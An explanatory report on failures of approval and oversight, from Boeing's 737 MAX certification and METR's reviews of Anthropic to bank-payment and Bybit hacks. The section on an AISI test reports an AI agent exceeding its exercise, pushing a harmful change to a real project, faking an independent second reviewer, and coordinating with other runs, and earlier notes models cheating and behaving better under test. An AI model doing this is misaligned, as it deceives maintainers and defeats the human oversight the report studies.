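Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

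| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic | Four delegates came to know this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a "new function" might need more certification and training. A delegate agreed | The committee found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
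| December 2015 | A delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and colleagues largely dismissed the question | Nobody passed on the concern |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials let Boeing drop MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | A delegate questioned repeated activations after a test flight, and Boeing made minor adjustments | Nobody passed on the concern |

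The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a bad sensor on a Lion Air flight led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March and killed 157.

Delegates had noticed both of the main weaknesses, the single sensor and the repeated activation, more than two years before the first crash. This is good evidence for using insiders, since an outside inspector might never have thought to ask about either one. But no rule required delegates to report these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing's procedures made it hard for them to contact the agency directly.

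Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyer told the committee that staff at the 2013 meeting had agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the staff would use the name internally and tell outsiders that MCAS was an addition to the older system.

The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes. Boeing didn't list MCAS as one, so the FAA didn't focus on it, according to an inspector general's report quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. FAA test pilots learned of the more powerful version of MCAS in the summer of 2016, but few others at the agency did. A clerk who approves a payment after reading only the AI agent's summary relies on the agent in the same way.

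### Pressure on the delegates and on the FAA

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a finding. Two senior managers of the MAX program told the committee that they knew of the results but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem.

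Some government employees faced pressure too. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a later FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited across the FAA's safety organization responded, so the figure may not be representative.

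### The defense of delegation

Supporters of the system can point to its safety record. Between 2010 and 2018, one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, in roughly 90 million flights. Even the Department of Transportation inspector general's critical February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, credits the FAA with an excellent record. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established procedures in certifying the 737 MAX, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

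The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. It covers only US airlines, so it includes neither 737 MAX crash. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and many of the aircraft had designs that regulators approved before Boeing began appointing its own delegates.

The stronger argument is that the FAA couldn't easily do the work itself. Some engineers in its Boeing office were new and had little certification experience. If the agency had taken back all 91 tasks without hiring more experts, it might not have read the MCAS documents any more carefully. In a report written by Democratic staff, the House committee criticized how much the FAA had delegated but also wanted delegates to be able to communicate directly with the agency. The committee looked only at Boeing's delegates, so its findings may not apply to other manufacturers.

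### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept delegation but requires the FAA to approve each new delegate and provide advisers whom delegates can consult. Supervisors who interfere with a delegate's work face fines, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS.

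It also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its delegates had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

Boeing has since regained most of the authority it lost. In 2025 the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general power to act for the agency. The final safety check on each finished aircraft falls under a separate power, which the FAA took back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA fully returned this power in July 2026. Boeing and the FAA had done the checks in alternate weeks since September 2025, and the FAA said they were making similar findings.

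Taking turns was a sensible test because it would probably have exposed a large difference in strictness. But Boeing knew about the comparison, and the two sides presumably checked different aircraft. The test wouldn't have revealed a defect that both tended to miss. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges re-measured the same plants the auditors had visited.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

AI developers also write much of the safety case for their own products. The best documented outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes.

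Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report in February, including five passages that it hid from the public. It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought some of the evidence was weak, partly because Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognizes a test. In its own measurements of abilities, METR had found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it hadn't searched for cheating in the same way each time.

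METR's second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 49% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. Five employees at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw only summaries of those exchanges, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

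Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out in the original version of its review that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The FAA had no comparable evidence of its own about MCAS.

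### Who controlled the reviews

Anthropic decided what METR could see and which passages of its own report to redact. METR found those redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. Anthropic could also redact METR's reviews. METR reworded a minor point about the model's training in the first review, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the second.

Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews entirely. METR accepted this while the two organizations were testing the arrangement, but wants to end the general veto in future. Because METR was free to say that a review was under way, outsiders would probably have noticed a veto.

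METR had no power to stop a release, and Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks when METR finished its first review. Boeing's delegates, by contrast, could withhold an approval, but they worked for the company that wanted it.

Outside reviews of other developers depend on similar permission. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. British and American government institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, and Google DeepMind has given the British institute early access to its Gemini models. All of these tests were voluntary. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking it to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that under a voluntary system companies decide how much to commit to.

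Working closely with a developer makes a review better informed. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from its first review after Anthropic revised its report. METR also settled a few points based on private answers, which readers can't check.

A reviewer who depends on a developer for future access has a reason to be lenient. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so its incentives are better than those of Gujarat's auditors. Its verdict that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate" also suggests that the need for access hasn't kept it from criticizing the company. But because Anthropic chose who got access, outsiders can't tell whether a different reviewer would have asked harder questions.

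### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who would do the checking | What could stop a model | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
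| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |

None of these proposals is law, and a new Congress takes over in January. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A separate proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would also place federal examiners in AI companies, with full access to facilities and models. It is based on how large banks and nuclear power plants are supervised.

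Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now.

### How the proposals compare with the Boeing record

The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but approved it. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, is therefore not enough if the approver doesn't know what to ask. Companies would also have to report serious concerns their staff raise, including concerns that managers have dismissed. Employees would need a way to reach examiners without going through those managers.

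The best argument for the SAFE AI Act is that examiners who run their own tests would rely less on what a company tells them. But examiners also need protection from company influence. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again. An AI company that helped set up an examiner's test could influence the result in the same way.

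An approval also has to lapse when the product changes, as it must when someone edits an approved payment. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the FAA had formed its view of the system. AI developers often update their models and safeguards, so a single approval at launch could soon be out of date. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would at least start earlier, testing models before companies used them internally.

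The government would need enough examiners to review AI developers. Two FAA technical specialists for each Boeing aircraft program were probably too few, and AI companies can pay experts far more than a government agency can. Under the SAFE AI Act, the final decision would rest with the commerce secretary, a political appointee who could come under pressure and might overrule worried examiners, as FAA managers overruled their engineers.

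If developers choose and pay the verification organizations in the other two bills, those organizations will have the same reason to please their clients that Gujarat's auditors had. The White House has already given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

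## Payments and code changes in which several approvals failed

Approvers can also fail when none of them benefits from approving. In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank payment that led to two years of litigation, though all of them were trying to handle it correctly.

### Three people with the same wrong belief

Citibank handled a loan for Revlon, a cosmetics company, and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, the bank meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent about $900 million, which included the principal of the loan.

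According to the trial judge's 2021 opinion, staff had to enter this payment in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to redirect the principal to an account inside the bank, which meant filling in three fields. One employee of a contractor entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in one field was enough.

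The bank's written instructions listed all three fields, so any of the approvers could have found the mistake by checking them. The software also displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning matched what the approvers expected.

At Citibank, a fourth approver from the same team might not have helped. Someone who knew only that $7.8 million was due could have stopped the payment on seeing that $900 million was leaving, even without understanding the software.

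Staff noticed the error the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. The trial judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep the money, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. The loan wasn't yet due, and the court held that such an "unexpected and surprising" repayment should have made the lenders suspect a mistake, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports. The lenders had information that might have exposed the error, but also a strong financial reason not to ask. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

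### Logins without the people

Citibank's approvers looked at the payment, but at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, hackers used stolen logins to send payment orders after the staff had gone home. The fullest account is Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) in its lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a bank in the Philippines, and others. It gives one side's allegations, although the business magazine CFO also reports that investigators found the hackers had taken control of login credentials.

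The hackers struck on the evening of Thursday, February 4, 2016, just after the weekend in Bangladesh began. They logged in to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to order payments, and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 36 orders for a total of nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed rejected 35 of them because they lacked a routing detail. The hackers added the detail and resent 34 of them. Four went through, for a total of $81 million.

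The one order that had been complete from the start sent $20 million to Sri Lanka. Staff at a bank there returned the money after noticing that the recipient's name contained the word "Fundation" and that the sum was unusually large.

On the complaint's account, the hackers could have supplied however many approvals Bangladesh Bank required, because they held every necessary login. The New York Fed's rejections were a second chance to catch the theft, but they presumably went back through the system the hackers were using, so the hackers learned what to fix without the bank's staff finding out. A phone call to a known official would have reached a person instead, though perhaps not until after the weekend.

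According to Bangladesh Bank, an operations manager at RCBC reported the transfers as suspicious. The stolen money had arrived in four accounts that had been unused for almost nine months. RCBC put a hold on the accounts on Friday evening, but senior managers removed it about 45 minutes later. By the complaint's figures, about $58 million was still in the accounts at that point, and nearly all of it was gone by the following Tuesday. If this is accurate, the operations manager had the information and understanding to catch the theft, but not the power to keep the hold in place. RCBC's lawyer called the lawsuit "nothing more than a political stunt" meant to shift blame for Bangladesh Bank's own security failings.

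Whether the hackers had help inside Bangladesh Bank is also disputed. Fortune (2016) reported that a Bangladeshi investigator had accused some of the bank's officials of deliberately exposing its computers. If the accusation is true, better login protection would have addressed only part of the problem.

### One false screen for every signer

On February 21, 2025, Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, was moving the cryptocurrency ether from its offline reserves to an account used for daily business. The transfer needed signatures from the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times article in the Oman Observer.

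All three used approval software from an outside supplier called Safe. Hackers had broken into Safe's systems and changed what the signers saw. Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Confirms $1.4 Billion Ethereum Hack, Blames 'Masked' Transaction* quotes Zhou as saying every signer saw the correct address. But the transaction they signed gave the hackers control of the reserves. About 30 minutes later, the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say the ether was gone.

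Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), and Bangladesh Bank also blames North Korea for the 2016 theft. Unlike Citibank, Bybit had no lenders to sue, and by March 20 the thieves had converted about 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Bybit borrowed from other companies and drew on its own reserves so that customers could still withdraw their money.

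Bybit's signers saw the right address on the screen, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. Ten more signers using the same software would have seen the same address. Bybit would have been better protected if one signer had decoded the transaction with a different supplier's software, because the hackers would then have had to break into both.

Bybit (2025) announced a few days later that a forensic review had found no sign that anyone had compromised its own systems. That finding does not clear the exchange's procedure, in which every signer relied on one supplier to show them what they were approving. Charles Guillemet, an executive at the security company Ledger, told the Times that Safe's tool suited hobbyists better than exchanges holding billions. Ledger sells a competing product, and Safe replied that some of the largest organizations in the industry use its software. Zhou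 said he should have paid more attention to the exchange's defenses.

### A second reviewer who didn't exist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a different kind of false approval in July 2026. It was giving AI agents difficult hacking exercises on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

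In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get a harmful change into a real open-source project. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had no connection with the test. When somebody objected in public, the agent defended the change and used a second account to pose as another person who had reviewed it and found nothing wrong. It planned the second account's comment to look independent, according to passages from AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

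The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. Two accounts supported the change and one opposed it, so a rule requiring approval from any two of three reviewers would have let it in. One party controlled both supporting accounts, as with Anderson's administrator who invents two users to authorize a payment.

The objector was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Reuters (2026) reports that he was looking for software projects to contribute to after more than 20 companies turned him down for internships. The replies from the two accounts made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked again and stood by his warning, still believing he was arguing with people.

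Several things made his judgment independent. He had no ties to the maintainer or to either account, and nobody had asked him to approve anything, so he had no deadline to meet and no colleague to please. Most importantly, he ran the code himself in an isolated environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), and saw what it did, so he didn't have to rely on anyone's description of the change.

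He also asked Claude to help evaluate the code. That check was less independent than it looked, because Anthropic makes both Claude and the model behind the agent, and related models often make the same errors. Claude was right in this case, but the test he ran himself was stronger evidence.

No rule required Demir to be there. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its own staff learned of the problem when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had to approve what the agent sent to the internet, so the maintainer's approval was the only one that could stop the change.

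The separate runs weren't fully isolated from each other either. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A company that has a second copy of an agent approve the first one's work should therefore make sure the two can't exchange messages outside the approval system.

AISI warned against generalizing from a few events under unusual conditions, and it couldn't say when the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. In later simulations described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Mythos 5 attempted a similar attack in 60% of trials, while the other models did so less often or never.

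### Which condition failed in each case

| Approver | Separate identity | Separate information | Understanding | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank's three approvers | Yes | No, they relied on the same entry and the same belief | No | Apparently |
| Holders of the stolen logins at Bangladesh Bank | No, the hackers acted for them | They saw nothing | They had no chance to use it | They had no chance to use it |
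| Bybit's three signers | Yes | No, one supplier's software informed them all | Of the transfer they saw, but not of the one they signed | Apparently |
| The agent's supportive reviewer | No | No | Irrelevant, because it would never have objected | No |
| Demir | Yes | Yes, he ran the code | Yes | He could object, but only the maintainer could refuse |

Citibank and Bybit each had three real approvers, more than most two-person rules require. Better training might have prevented Citibank's mistake, because the correct instructions existed and the approvers would have followed them. But it wouldn't have helped Bybit's signers much if their only tool for reading the transaction showed them false information.

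Apart from the hold that RCBC's managers allegedly removed, these failures had little to do with whether approvers were free to refuse. That freedom can still matter, but only after an approver notices a problem, and most of these approvers noticed nothing. Boeing's delegates are better evidence on pressure to approve, because some of them did see a danger.

The people who noticed something wrong in time were all outside the chain of approval. The Sri Lankan bank noticed a misspelled name, RCBC's operations manager saw money arrive in dormant accounts, and Demir saw what the code did. Each looked at the action's effect or destination, while the approvers had mostly looked at the request. This gives AI companies a reason to let people who receive or store a copy of model weights question the transfer, even after two people have approved it.

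### The approvals that never become cases

These cases don't show how often second approvals fail. Suppose that second approvers at a group of banks see 1,000 bad payments and stop 950. The 50 that get through may lead to lawsuits and news reports, while the 950 leave only a line in a log. If the approvers had stopped just 50, there would be more scandals. But every scandal would involve a failed second approval in either case, so readers can't tell from the scandals whether approvers catch 95% of bad payments or 5%.

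The four cases can't show which cause is most common either. This section includes them because their causes differ, and because large losses and a government disclosure left detailed records. A smaller error, such as misreading a $9,000 invoice, wouldn't have led to a court opinion. Investigators can also identify a screen that showed false information more easily than a moment's inattention, so inattention may be a more frequent cause than these cases suggest.

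AISI's incident is unusual because it includes a successful refusal and a known number of runs. It became known only because AISI traced the activity to its own test. Otherwise the public record would have contained an ordinary rejected change, and Demir would still think he had caught a human hacker. A company that wants to know how much harm its second approvers prevent therefore has to record their refusals and reasons, and find out what each refused request would have done.
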